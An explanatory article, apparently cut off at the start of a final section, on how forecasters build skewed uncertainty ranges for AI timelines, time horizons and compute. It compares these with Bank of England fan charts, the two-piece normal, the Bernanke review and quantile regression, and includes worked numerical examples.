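# How forecasters build asymmetric uncertainty ranges for AI capabilities and compute

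## What is a skewed uncertainty interval, and why do AI forecasts produce them?

A skewed, or asymmetric, uncertainty interval is a forecast range whose two ends lie at unequal distances from its central value. Such intervals are common in forecasts of artificial intelligence. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation whose headline milestone is the full automation of coding, the forecaster Eli Lifland gave his overall timeline a central value of mid-2032, with a one-in-ten chance of a date before mid-2027 and a one-in-ten chance of a date after 2085. The early end of that range is five years from the central value, while the late end is more than fifty years from it.

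Forecasters of AI progress work mostly with four quantities. The time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by the time a skilled human needs. A benchmark score is a system's mark on a fixed set of test problems. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. An arrival date is when AI first passes some threshold, such as doing all of a company's programming.

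Any range for these quantities is based on a predictive distribution, which is the set of probabilities that the forecaster gives to the possible values. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of that distribution lies, so the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below the 10% quantile. An 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile. In *Prediction Intervals*, Chatfield (1998) described such intervals as a way to show the likely uncertainty in a single-number forecast, and warned that they tend to be too narrow because models usually predict new data less well than they fit old data.

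A distribution also has more than one centre. The mode is the most likely value, the median is the 50% quantile, and the mean is the average of all values weighted by their probabilities. In a symmetric bell curve the three coincide. They come apart in this invented forecast of the time horizon at the end of next year:

| Time horizon | 10 hours | 20 hours | 40 hours | 80 hours | 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
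| Probability | 35% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

The mode is 10 hours. The median is 20 hours, because the running total of probability passes 50% there. The mean is 33.5 hours, and 8 of those hours come from the 160-hour outcome, which has only a 5% chance. The 80% interval runs from 10 to 80 hours, so it extends 10 hours below the median and 60 hours above it. An interval whose upper end is further from the median than its lower end is skewed upward, which for a date means skewed later.

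People have argued over whether to publish the mode or the median of a skewed forecast. *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord published by Forethought, describes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario "AI 2027", for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's mode, or most likely year, is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and his median is 2030. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the essay, one reader found it a bit disingenuous to build a public scenario around the most likely year when the authors' medians were later. A co-author of the scenario replied that the mode is a fair choice if it lies between roughly the 15% and 85% quantiles and the authors are open about it. He added that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

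Forecasters sometimes add skew deliberately, as central banks do with the two-piece normal, a bell curve whose halves have different spreads. In AI forecasting, much of the skew is instead a by-product of the arithmetic.

### Growth, and dates read off a growing curve

Suppose a forecaster thinks the time horizon is equally likely to double two, three or four times a year. These rates are symmetric around three, and over two years they give four, six or eight doublings, so the horizon grows 16-fold, 64-fold or 256-fold. The lowest growth factor is 48 below the middle one and the highest is 192 above it, so the mean, 112, is far above the median, 64.

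The lopsidedness disappears on a log scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, because 16, 64 and 256 are each a factor of four apart. Statisticians routinely take logarithms of a growing series, fit a model with symmetric errors to them, and convert the results back. According to R-bloggers' *The forecast mean after back-transformation* (2014), the conversion preserves the share of outcomes that the intervals cover, and the converted central forecast is a median if the errors are symmetric on the transformed scale. The textbook section *Transformations and adjustments* notes that the choice of transformation can substantially change the range even where it hardly changes the central forecast.

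A forecaster can also ask when the horizon will have grown 32-fold, which takes five doublings. At two, three or four doublings a year, the wait is 30, 20 or 15 months. Compared with the middle case, slow growth delays the date by ten months, while fast growth brings it forward by only five. The same symmetric belief about growth rates therefore gives a range skewed high for the horizon's level and skewed late for the date. The two skews are consistent because fast growth stretches the first range and slow growth stretches the second.

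This time a log scale does not quite restore the balance, because 30 months is 1.5 times 20, while 20 is 1.33 times 15. The remaining skew depends on which quantity the forecaster treated as symmetric. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, stated their uncertainty as a doubling time, the time in which the horizon doubles, with a median of 4.5 months and an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months. (The AI Futures Project replaced that forecast in December 2025, but its inputs still make clear examples.) Those ends are a factor of 1.8 below the median and 2 above it, so they are nearly balanced on a log scale. Five doublings then take 22.5 months, with a range from 12.5 to 45, so the range of dates is nearly balanced too. The range of levels is still skewed on a log scale. Two years of growth gives 5.3 doublings in the middle case, 2.7 at the slow end and 9.6 at the fast end, which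 multiply the horizon by about 40, 6 and 776. Elapsed time is proportional to the doubling time, while the logarithm of the level is proportional to its reciprocal, so a range of doubling times cannot be balanced on a log scale for both dates and levels.

Lifland's uncertainty about the time horizon a superhuman coder would need widens the range of arrival dates but adds no skew of its own. His median is 10 years of human work, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, which looks very lopsided on a linear axis. But each end is a factor of 120 from the median, or 6.9 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, that shifts the arrival date by 31 months in either direction.

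Uncertainty about the doubling time adds skew even when the number of doublings is fixed. The starting point in early 2025 was a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability. A horizon of ten years of work, at 2,000 working hours a year, is 16.3 doublings away. Reaching it takes 73 months at the median doubling time, 41 months at the fast end and 147 at the slow end, so the fast end arrives about 33 months earlier than the median and the slow end 73 months later.

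### Scores with a ceiling

Benchmark scores cannot compound forever because they are capped at 100%. Forecasters usually handle this cap by working in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of problems solved divided by the share failed. A forecast of 90% has odds of 9 to 1, or log-odds of 2.2. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 2.72 and gives 96%, while subtracting 1 gives 77%. An interval that is symmetric in log-odds therefore extends about 6 percentage points above the forecast and 13 below it.

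The direction of this skew depends only on whether the forecast score is below or above 50%. The same margin of ±1 in log-odds gives a range of 4% to 23% around a forecast of 10%, which is skewed upward, and a symmetric range of 27% to 73% around a forecast of 50%. A forecaster who tracks one benchmark from its release until models have nearly solved it will therefore publish intervals that skew first upward and then downward, even if their opinion about the risks never changes.

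For a score between any floor $a$ and ceiling $b$, the textbook section *Ensuring forecasts stay within limits* has a general version, in which $x$ is the score and $y$ the quantity to forecast:

$$y = \log\frac{x-a}{b-x}$$

Forecasters don't always know the ceiling. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with open-ended scoring. They set the floor at 0 and gave the ceiling a normal distribution with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.25. With the ceiling fixed at 2.0, a forecast of 1.5 (the score at which they considered the benchmark solved) plus or minus 1 on the transformed scale gives a range of about 1.05 to 1.78, again skewed downward. Moving the ceiling by 0.25 shifted their forecast date for reaching 1.5 by about half a year. The 80% interval in their graph reflected only uncertainty about the ceiling, and they cautioned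 readers not to treat it as their actual beliefs.

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa applied the logistic curve to the share of AI research and development that AI can do by itself. He chose it as the simplest way to map any number into the range from 0 to 1, and because, past the halfway mark, each further unit of progress should automate a constant fraction of the remaining work. In his model, going from 50% to 73% requires effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) to grow by a factor of between 4.5 and 67. The next equal step on the log-odds scale requires the same growth factor again but adds only 15 points, from 73% to 88%.

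### Skew that remains on a log scale

All of this skew can arise even when the forecaster has no opinion about whether the estimate is more likely to be too high or too low. For example, Lifland estimated that once AI could do the work itself, it would need another 6.9 months to become cheap and fast enough, with an 80% interval from 1 to 48 months. He and Jurkovic modelled such gaps as lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the quantity follows an ordinary bell curve. The median is then the geometric mean of the two ends of the interval, here the square root of 1 × 48. If the bell curve has standard deviation σ, the mean is the median times $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ and the mode, or most likely value, is the median times $e^{-\sigma^2}$. For this interval σ is about 1.5, which puts the mean at 22 months and the mode at 0.7 months, below the bottom of the 80% interval. Yet Lifland allowed for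 a sevenfold error in both directions and did not say that delay was the greater risk.

A reader can check for such a view by dividing the median by the lower end and the upper end by the median. Calendar years have no natural zero, so for arrival dates the division has to use the wait from the day of the forecast. Three people's overall timelines, each for a somewhat different milestone, come out as follows beside the lognormal gap:

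| Forecast | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | Median ÷ lower end | Upper end ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and speed gap, Lifland and Jurkovic | 1 month | 6.9 months | 48 months | 7 | 7 |
| Kokotajlo, as reported by Forethought | 1 year | 4 years | 25 years | 4 | 6 |
| Ord, Forethought | 3 years | 12 years | 100 years | 4 | 8 |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | 1.5 years | 6.5 years | 59 years | 4 | 9 |

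All three timelines are still skewed late. Kokotajlo's skew is weak, since moving his early end from twelve months to eight would balance the ratios. For Ord and Lifland, balancing them would mean cutting the early end by half or more. Inverting growth rates to get dates may explain some of the remaining skew. The rest has to come from beliefs about the world, and the sources give several.

One cause of skew is that a forecast can combine several possible growth patterns. Lifland gave a 45% chance that time horizons would keep doubling at a steady pace, a 45% chance of "superexponential" growth, with each doubling 10% shorter than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% longer. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, sixteen doublings take 72 months at the steady pace, 37 if growth accelerates and 162 if it slows. The slow case is 90 months later than the steady case, while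 the fast case is only 35 months earlier. But the slow case has less than a quarter of the fast case's probability, so the probability-weighted mean (65 months) falls below the median (72 months). A longer tail on one side of an interval may therefore only show that surprises on that side would be larger, not that they are more likely.

Forecasters disagree about how likely each regime is, and they rely more on argument than on data. The AI Futures Project argues that some future system will outperform humans at tasks of every length. That system's time horizon would be infinite, so the trend must bend upward at some point to reach it. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many fit into 45 months. A reader with a physics background, commenting on the post, objected that a system is superhuman once its horizon exceeds a human career, and steady doubling can reach that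 finite length. In reply, the AI Futures Project defended its preference but accepted steady growth towards a lower required horizon as a reasonable alternative, which its model allows. Kokotajlo reports that assuming steady growth, with his other settings unchanged, delays full coding automation by five years, to 2034. Kwa found that changing the acceleration parameter could move the date from 2028 to 2049. He took this as a reason to leave time horizons out of his own model, because he doubts that anyone can define them well enough to estimate the parameter precisely.

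Bottlenecks are another regime, and modellers often leave them out of the simulation. Kwa expects any reasonable model to put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 "unless AI progress hits a wall or is deliberately slowed". Hitting a wall here means that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, no new architecture arrives and the laboratories find nothing else worth scaling up. Lifland and Jurkovic also assumed no catastrophe, no government or self-imposed slowdown and no serious disruption of supply chains. Each of these excluded events would mainly delay arrival, so an unconditional forecast should have a later upper end and about the same lower end.

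A more gradual slowdown in compute growth also stretches the late side of the interval. Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then 2-fold in 2030, slowing to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. Suppose a forecaster is unsure by a factor of ten how much compute a milestone needs. That uncertainty spans 2.4 years at the early pace and more than ten at the final pace. The AI Futures Project said in its replies that another year of data might therefore leave its forecasters less certain if the data pointed to later dates, because the same uncertainty would spread over more calendar years.

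The extreme case is an event that may never happen. If a forecaster gives any probability to "never", the arrival date has no finite mean, because that outcome has no year to include in the average. The median still exists if "never" has less than half the probability, and the 90% quantile exists if it has less than a tenth. Below those limits, adding "never" moves the upper quantiles much more than the lower ones. For example, if a wait has a median of 6.5 years and a balanced lognormal 80% interval from 1.5 to 28 years, adding a 6% chance of "never" raises the median to 7.1 years and the upper end to 47 years, but hardly changes the lower end. A few percentage points of "never" are enough to produce most of the late skew in Lifland's row of the table.

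Forecasters rarely state that probability. Kokotajlo came close when he gave a 6% chance of no artificial general intelligence (a looser milestone than the one in the table) by 2050. Other published ranges have no fixed upper end. Lifland's overall forecast of April 2025 originally ran from 2026 to 2050, but a correction four days after publication changed the upper end to "later than 2050". For superintelligence, a commenter in the Forum discussion reported 10% to 90% quantile ranges of 2027 to 2195 for Kokotajlo and 2028 to 2165 for Lifland. It is hard to believe that anyone can distinguish 2165 from 2195, so these distant upper ends are probably best read as a sign that the forecaster gives close to a tenth of the probability to outcomes outside the trend.

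### Preparing for an event with a lopsided range

Someone who must prepare for an event seldom pays the same price for being early as for being late. Let being caught unready cost $c_u$ for each year of delay, and let standing ready too soon cost $c_e$ for each year of waiting. Pushing the readiness date $d$ back by a little saves $c_e$ if the event has not yet come and costs $c_u$ if it has. The two effects balance where the probability $F(d)$ of arrival before $d$ satisfies

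$$F(d) = \frac{c_e}{c_e + c_u}$$

The best date to plan for is therefore a quantile of the forecast, and which quantile depends on how the harm of being too early compares with the harm of being too late. A safety agency for which a year unready is nine times as bad as a year of waiting should be ready by the 10% quantile, which is mid-2027 on Lifland's numbers. An investor who loses nine times as much by building too soon as by building too late should aim for the 90% quantile, 2085. A forecast of "2032, give or take five years" would do the agency little harm, because the range starts in 2027, but the range ends in 2037, almost half a century before the investor's date.

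RAND researchers Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the same point about users without the algebra in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They observe that a government official and a venture capitalist may accept identical forecasts and still choose differently. They advise planners to prepare for plausible, damaging scenarios even when they are unlikely, as defence planners do for a Taiwan contingency, partly because the field has no stock of resolved forecasts for testing anyone's calibration. This also limits the quantile rule, since an untested 10% quantile is a shaky basis for a deadline.

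Ord applies the argument to Kokotajlo's distribution, which implies a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% after that. A planner who plans only for the likeliest term ignores 65% of the probability. Ord wants governments to hedge more against early arrival. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he kept his median of 2038 but would not rule out transformative AI within nine months. He also defends slow projects. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI in that time at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value.

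One commenter in the Forum discussion gives even odds of fully automated AI research within five years, but thinks most people should still work on scenarios where it arrives early. He argues that early arrival is riskier, that fewer people are working on the problem now, and that it is easier to plan for a world that has changed little. He expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, and has seen less benefit in the other direction.

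## How do central banks build a skewed fan chart?

A fan chart shows past data as a line and the forecast as shaded probability bands that widen further into the future. The Bank of England published its first one, for inflation, in February 1996. The Bank's policymakers debated how skewed the range should be and then chose a distribution to match, whereas in many AI forecasts the long tail results from the calculation.

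*The Inflation Report projections* (Britton, Fisher and Whitley, 1998) sets out the procedure. The fan chart replaced an older Bank of England chart that showed a single projected path inside a shaded band, which extended on each side by the average absolute error of the Bank's forecasts over the previous ten years. If errors follow a bell curve, a band of that width contains about 57% of outcomes, but readers often took its edges for the highest and lowest values inflation could reach. They also focused on small movements in the central path, while the Bank spent at least as much time in its meetings on how that path might be wrong.

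### Centre, width and skew

The Bank started with the central projection. The Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), the nine people who set UK interest rates, chose the assumptions about the economy that it found most likely, and staff ran them through a model. The Bank treated the resulting path as the mode of the distribution, but accepted that even the most likely value was unlikely to be exactly right.

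To set the fan's width, staff started with the variance of the Bank's forecast errors over the previous ten years. The committee then decided whether the next two years looked more or less uncertain than that decade. Britton and colleagues warned that forecasters are always tempted to see the present as unusually uncertain, because unusual shocks keep arriving. They also noted that forecasts had been more accurate than the uncertainty in statistical models would suggest.

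The skew came from specific risks to the forecast. In 1997, for example, several British building societies became banks and gave their members windfall gains. The Bank's central assumption was that people would spend only a small part of the money in the first year, but it thought spending was much more likely to be above that amount than below it. To quantify such a risk, staff reran the model with a plausible alternative assumption in the direction of the risk and recorded how much the inflation forecast changed. The committee gave each alternative a probability weight. Staff multiplied each change by its weight and added up the results to get the balance of risks. Because a probability-weighted average of forecasts estimates the mean, and the central projection is the mode, the Bank interpreted this sum as the mean minus the mode.

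The process took three meetings over about a month. Nobody presented a forecast at the first. Staff brought a draft to the second and adjusted it after the third. If the committee disliked the resulting distribution, staff changed the alternative assumptions, their weights or the model's responses until the committee was satisfied. The committee's view of the overall distribution therefore influenced how staff treated the individual risks, as well as the other way round. The forecast also assumed that short-term interest rates would stay constant, so the fan chart left out uncertainty about policy, much as Lifland and Jurkovic's AI timelines left out a government slowdown.

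### The two-piece normal

With a centre, a width and a skew in hand, the Bank still needed a shape. It used the two-piece normal, which joins the left half of one bell curve to the right half of another at their shared peak. If $\mu$ is the mode, $\sigma_1$ the left spread and $\sigma_2$ the right spread, the density is

$$f(x)=\frac{\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2}\times\begin{cases}\exp\left(-\dfrac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma_1^2}\right) & x<\mu\\[2ex] \exp\left(-\dfrac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma_2^2}\right) & x\ge\mu\end{cases}$$

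The factor in front makes the total probability equal one. A share $\sigma_1/(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)$ of the probability lies below the mode, so the wider side also holds more of the probability. The other two properties that a forecaster needs are

$$\text{mean}-\text{mode}=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,(\sigma_2-\sigma_1),\qquad \text{variance}=\left(1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\right)(\sigma_2-\sigma_1)^2+\sigma_1\sigma_2 .$$

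The balance of risks therefore fixes the difference between the two spreads, and the variance then fixes their product.

Britton and colleagues wrote the same curve with one spread $\sigma$ and a skewness parameter $\gamma$ between −1 and 1:

$$f(x)=\frac{2}{\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\gamma}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\bigl[1+\gamma\,\mathrm{sgn}(x-\mu)\bigr]\right)$$

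Here $\mathrm{sgn}(x-\mu)$ is +1 above the mode and −1 below it, and the first fraction is the normalising constant. Comparing the exponents gives $\sigma_1=\sigma/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ and $\sigma_2=\sigma/\sqrt{1+\gamma}$. A negative $\gamma$ makes the right spread, $\sigma_2$, larger, so the forecast is skewed upward. $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the distribution only when $\gamma$ is zero.

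The skew of a two-piece normal is limited. Even if the left spread shrinks to zero, the mean lies only about 1.3 standard deviations above the mode. If a committee combines a small variance with a large balance of risks, there may be no two-piece normal that fits both.

### A worked forecast of the time horizon

Suppose an AI forecaster wants a fan chart for the time horizon one year from now. The numbers in this example are invented. The horizon today is 3 hours, and the most likely growth over the year is 3 doublings. Errors in past forecasts of one-year growth have had a standard deviation of about 1 doubling, and the forecaster keeps that as the fan's width.

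Two risks stand out. New training methods might accelerate progress and add 2 doublings, and the forecaster gives this a weight of 25%. A bottleneck in computing power might take away 1 doubling, with a weight of 18%. The balance of risks is

$$0.25\times 2+0.18\times(-1)=+0.32\text{ doublings.}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.80, gives a difference between the spreads of 0.40. Spreads of 0.8 on the left and 1.2 on the right have that difference and an overall standard deviation of 1.01. In the Bank's notation, these spreads correspond to $\gamma=-0.38$ and $\sigma=0.94$.

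To read off a quantile $x_p$, let $\Phi^{-1}$ be the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Below the mode,

$$x_p=\mu+\sigma_1\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{p\,(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)}{2\sigma_1}\right),$$

and above it,

$$x_p=\mu-\sigma_2\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{(1-p)(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)}{2\sigma_2}\right).$$

For the 10% quantile, the bracket is 0.125, which lies 1.15 spreads below the centre of a bell curve, so the quantile is 3 − 0.8 × 1.15 = 2.08 doublings. The same steps on the upper side give a median of 3.25 and a 90% quantile of 4.66. Starting from today's 3 hours, the median forecast is 28.5 hours, with an 80% interval from about 12.7 to 76 hours. The upper end is 2.7 times the median and the median is 2.2 times the lower end, so some of the skew remains on a log scale. Here it reflects a stated opinion that acceleration is the greater risk.

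The fan matches that opinion less well in the tail. If there is a 25% chance that growth will centre on 5 doublings, at least 12.5% of the probability should lie above 5, but this fan has only 6% there. The balance of risks reflects only a scenario's effect on the mean. A 10% chance of 5 extra doublings would therefore produce the same fan as a 25% chance of 2 extra doublings, because both add 0.5 to the mean.

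Part of the problem is that the range may be too narrow. Taken literally, the two risks alone produce a standard deviation of 1.04 doublings, before any ordinary forecast error. Unless past errors already include years of acceleration and years of bottleneck, the forecaster should add the two sources of variance, which gives a standard deviation of 1.44. The balance of risks stays at 0.32, but the spreads grow to 1.23 and 1.64. The 80% interval then runs from 1.5 to 5.2 doublings, or roughly 9 to 112 hours, and the chance of 5 doublings or more rises to 13%. A forecaster who copies the Bank's method should revisit the variance whenever the scenarios' effects are large compared with past errors.

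Britton and colleagues wrote that in extreme cases, where the committee had in mind two quite distinct and nearly equally likely scenarios, the Bank could draw a distribution with two humps instead of one. That shape may suit some AI forecasts better, such as Lifland's, which gives equal odds to steady and accelerating growth.

### What the bands contain

To draw the fan, staff calculated the variance and skew for one and two years ahead and interpolated for the quarters between. At each date, they drew the darkest band by moving outwards from the mode in both directions, keeping the probability density equal at the band's two edges, until it contained 10% of the probability. They continued outwards in the same way, adding a pair of paler bands for each further 10%, and stopped after eight pairs.

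The shading therefore covers 90% of the probability. The two-piece normal distribution has no upper or lower limit, so a ninth pair of bands would extend beyond the chart in both directions, and the Bank left that area white. The Bank of England's *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* explains that inflation should fall inside the fan on 90 out of 100 occasions. Inflation should therefore fall outside a correct fan one time in ten, and anyone who reads the outer edge as a limit will wrongly count those misses as failures.

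Equal density has another consequence that is harder to see. When a distribution is skewed, it leaves different amounts of probability outside the two edges. In the worked example with spreads of 0.8 and 1.2, the choices compare like this:

| Interval | Lower edge | Upper edge | Probability below | Probability above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, from the 10% to the 90% quantile | 2.08 doublings | 4.66 doublings | 10% | 10% |
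| 80%, equal density | 1.97 doublings | 4.54 doublings | 8% | 12% |
| 90%, equal density (edge of the Bank's fan) | 1.68 doublings | 4.97 doublings | 4% | 6% |

The equal-density interval is the shortest one that holds 80% of the probability. But a reader who assumes that the remaining 20% is split evenly above and below it will underestimate the upside risk in the forecast. The darkest band is also a poor guide to the middle of the distribution. In this example, it runs from 2.90 to 3.15 doublings, while the median falls in the next band out and the mean in the one after that.

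Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, objected to the bands and to the mode at their centre. The Bank defined monetary stability in terms of average inflation over several years, and the mode underestimates that average when risks are on the upside. He redrew the fan with central intervals, which leave equal probability above and below them, and argued that this better reflected how far the risks lay above the inflation target.

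Wallis also asked which users the Bank's choices would suit. The mode is the best single forecast for someone with an "all-or-nothing" loss, which is zero if the forecast is right and the same for every miss, however large. Wallis thought this unrealistic, and he seems right, because a central bank that expects 2% inflation is in much more trouble at 10% than at 2.5%. In *An Assessment of Bank of England and National Institute Inflation Forecast Uncertainties* (2004), he added that a single number is enough only when the loss grows with the square of the outcome, and that the number needed is then the mean. Other users generally need the whole distribution, as did the planners with a deadline in the previous section.

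AI forecasters have another reason to prefer Wallis's version, because they often convert between doublings and hours. The conversion preserves quantiles but not the mode. The most likely growth is three doublings, which gives a horizon of 24 hours, but the most likely horizon in hours is about 18, because each further doubling spreads its probability over twice as many hours. The mean is about 39 hours. The edges of a fan with equal-density bands would also depend on whether the forecaster drew it in doublings or hours.

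### Where the committee's numbers came from

The method depends on the committee choosing the chart's width and skew well. Of the 22 one-year-ahead inflation forecasts that Wallis examined in 2004, 13 skewed upward, five were symmetric and four skewed downward. The skews were mostly small. On average, the mean exceeded the mode by 0.075 percentage points, less than a fifth of the standard deviation of the actual forecast errors.

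The National Institute of Economic and Social Research, a British research institute, did not skew its ranges. It drew a symmetric bell curve around its own inflation forecast, with a spread equal to that of its past errors, because earlier tests had not rejected that shape. For most of its forecasts, it used errors going back to 1982, which included periods of much higher inflation. When the institute moved the start date to 1994, the spread fell substantially. Wallis concluded that both forecasters relied on errors from monetary regimes that no longer existed, and that both had made their ranges too wide. AI forecasters also have to choose how far back to measure errors, and they have far fewer past forecasts to use.

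Two former members of the MPC have described how it used judgement in practice. Kate Barker, who served from 2001 to 2010, recalls that the committee widened the fans during the financial crisis, but that it never seemed appropriate in her time to say uncertainty had fallen. Britton and colleagues had warned of this temptation. Charles Goodhart, a member until 2000, reports that under Mark Carney, a later governor, the Bank kept the two-year-ahead inflation fan at a constant width with no skew. Both accounts appear in a collection of replies to a review that made the argument over fan charts more pressing.

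### The case for scenarios

Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, wrote that review for the Bank of England in 2024 under the title *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*. He recommended that the Bank eliminate the fan charts. By then, staff based the initial ranges on forecast errors since 2004, with less weight on those of 2020, and Bernanke considered this a defensible first step. He objected to the committee's later adjustments to width and skew, which, from what he observed and heard in interviews, had "little or no explicit grounding in data or quantitative analysis" and conveyed a false sense of precision.

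Bernanke also found that the inflation and output fans were inconsistent with each other, because the committee's adjustments did not systematically account for the links between the two variables. A demand shock usually moves inflation and output in the same direction, while a jump in oil prices moves them in opposite directions, so a change in the skew of one chart should alter the other. Britton and colleagues had said that using the same models and judgements for both charts would keep them consistent. Accounting for the links properly would take hundreds of simulations with different combinations of shocks, which Bernanke thought impractical. Most of the people he interviewed from the media and financial markets saw little value in the charts, even as a reminder that forecasts are uncertain.

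Bernanke proposed replacing the fan charts with a regular section on uncertainty, containing the Bank's record of forecast errors, a verbal account of the balance of risks, and alternative scenarios where they helped. He also proposed dropping the published mean forecasts, since they depend on the width and skew of the fans. He mentioned in a footnote that the Bank could instead build its whole forecast around means, but called this a radical step.

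Aikman and Barwell, in *The Bernanke Review*, collected replies from economists who follow the Bank. Several accepted the criticism of fan charts but disliked the proposal to use scenarios instead. Barwell, an economist at BNP Paribas Asset Management, argued that policy should respond to the mean of all possible outcomes, and that scenarios can illustrate the risks around the mode but can't determine the mean. He would have spent more effort on calibrating the fan, because having to put a number on the risks makes a committee think about them. Goodhart observed that there are a huge number of possible scenarios, and that choosing among them is surely even more ad hoc than drawing a fan. Barker thought the existing fans had probably outlived their usefulness. She liked the way scenarios separate uncertainties that a fan combines, but expected them to be worse at conveying uncertainty about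 how a known shock will affect the economy.

Aikman, a former Bank economist, raised the problem of accountability. Over a long enough period, anyone can check whether inflation fell inside each band as often as the Bank had said it would. It is not clear how to run such a check on a scenario with no probability attached. This seems the most serious objection to using scenarios in AI forecasting, where nobody has much of a track record yet. Michael Grady of Aviva Investors suggested combining scenarios with probabilities by having staff write several scenarios and state the probability of each, which the committee would then weight into a central projection.

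According to *Uncertainty Communication*, recent studies have found that telling the public about forecast uncertainty can immediately make people's expectations less firm. There is still little direct evidence that it protects a forecaster's credibility later, when the forecasts turn out to be wrong.

The Bank of England (2024) responded by committing to act on all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations. It agreed that fan charts had not been an effective way to tell the public about risks, and left open whether scenarios could replace them. In January 2026 it published its *Forecast Evaluation Report* on how past forecasts had performed. In April, with the conflict in the Middle East unsettling energy prices, the Bank went further than Bernanke had asked and published three scenarios with no central forecast, as MPC member Alan Taylor noted in his June speech *Central reservations*. Goodhart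 had predicted that abandoning the central projection would cause "a howl of rage" and would not be politically feasible.

The central projection has since returned. The Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) presents it as the MPC's "reasonable baseline", alongside two scenarios. In the baseline, inflation rises from 3.5% in September 2026 to around 5% by the middle of 2027. The adverse scenario assumes another sharp and lasting rise in energy prices, which feeds into wages and other prices much more strongly than in the baseline. In the other scenario, demand is too weak for that to happen. The Bank also applied illustrative interest-rate rules to all three paths. The rules give materially higher rates in the adverse case and lower rates later on if demand is weak.

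Like the Bank's 1998 forecast, the report has a central case and alternatives on each side, but its overview doesn't give the probabilities needed to turn them into a balance of risks. Readers can learn a good deal about how the Bank might react to each outcome, but to get the 90% quantile of inflation they have to supply the weights and the spread themselves.

### Letting data set the skew

Bernanke's complaint was that the committee's skews had no basis in data. Economists can supply one from market prices, or from quantile regression, which estimates the edges of a range directly from past outcomes. Ordinary regression estimates how the average outcome moves with some predictor. Quantile regression estimates how a chosen quantile moves with it. For the quantile $\tau$ of an outcome $y$ and a predictor $x$, the forecaster chooses the line $a+bx$ that minimises

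$$\sum_t \rho_\tau(y_t-a-bx_t),\qquad \rho_\tau(u)=\begin{cases}\tau u & u\ge 0\\ (1-\tau)\,|u| & u<0.\end{cases}$$

With $\tau=0.9$, an outcome one unit above the line adds 0.9 to the total penalty, and an outcome one unit below it adds 0.1. The line with the smallest total penalty therefore has about nine-tenths of the outcomes below it. The forecaster fits separate lines for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles and reads all three at today's value of the predictor. The outer lines don't have to stay at equal distances from the middle one, so the skew can change as conditions change.

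In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) applied the method to British data. They found that tighter financial conditions pull down the lower tail of economic growth in the near term, while global credit growth matters more in the medium term. Inflation expectations, oil prices and spare capacity in the economy contribute to the risk of persistently high inflation. They also compared their estimates with the Bank's fans, using roughly the information a forecaster could have had at each date. The regressions did better in some respects, especially in the tails. Regressions can therefore improve on a committee's judgement about skew, at least for an economy with decades of quarterly records.

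AI has no such records. A series that began in 2019 had produced only about seven separate one-year growth rates by 2026. If each year is an independent draw, there is a 48% chance that none of the seven came from the worst tenth of possible outcomes. The regression cannot make up for this, because with seven observations and one predictor, the fitted 10% line has no points below it and normally passes through two of them. The forecaster would then be publishing only the lower edge of what has happened so far as a 10% quantile.

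Measuring one-year growth every quarter would give more data points but not much more information, because consecutive measurements share three of their four quarters. For example, in Wallis's series of the Bank's one-year-ahead inflation forecasts, made every quarter, the correlation between one error and the next was 0.51.

Kwa expects growth in computing power to slow, but a regression that uses this growth as a predictor can't estimate how a slowdown would affect the lower tail if the data contain no slow years. Its range would then leave out the bottleneck in the worked example. Pooling several benchmarks would enlarge the sample, but many of the scores would come from the same few models, so progress on all the benchmarks would probably slow in the same years.

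## How are intervals drawn around measured capability trends?

AI forecasters have only seven one-year growth rates to learn from, too few to set the edges of a range from past data alone. The usual alternative is to extend a measured trend and estimate how wrong each part of it could be. The best-known such trend is the time horizon measured by METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and found that the 50% horizon of leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kwa wrote in a January 2026 METR note that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

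### From test results to a time horizon

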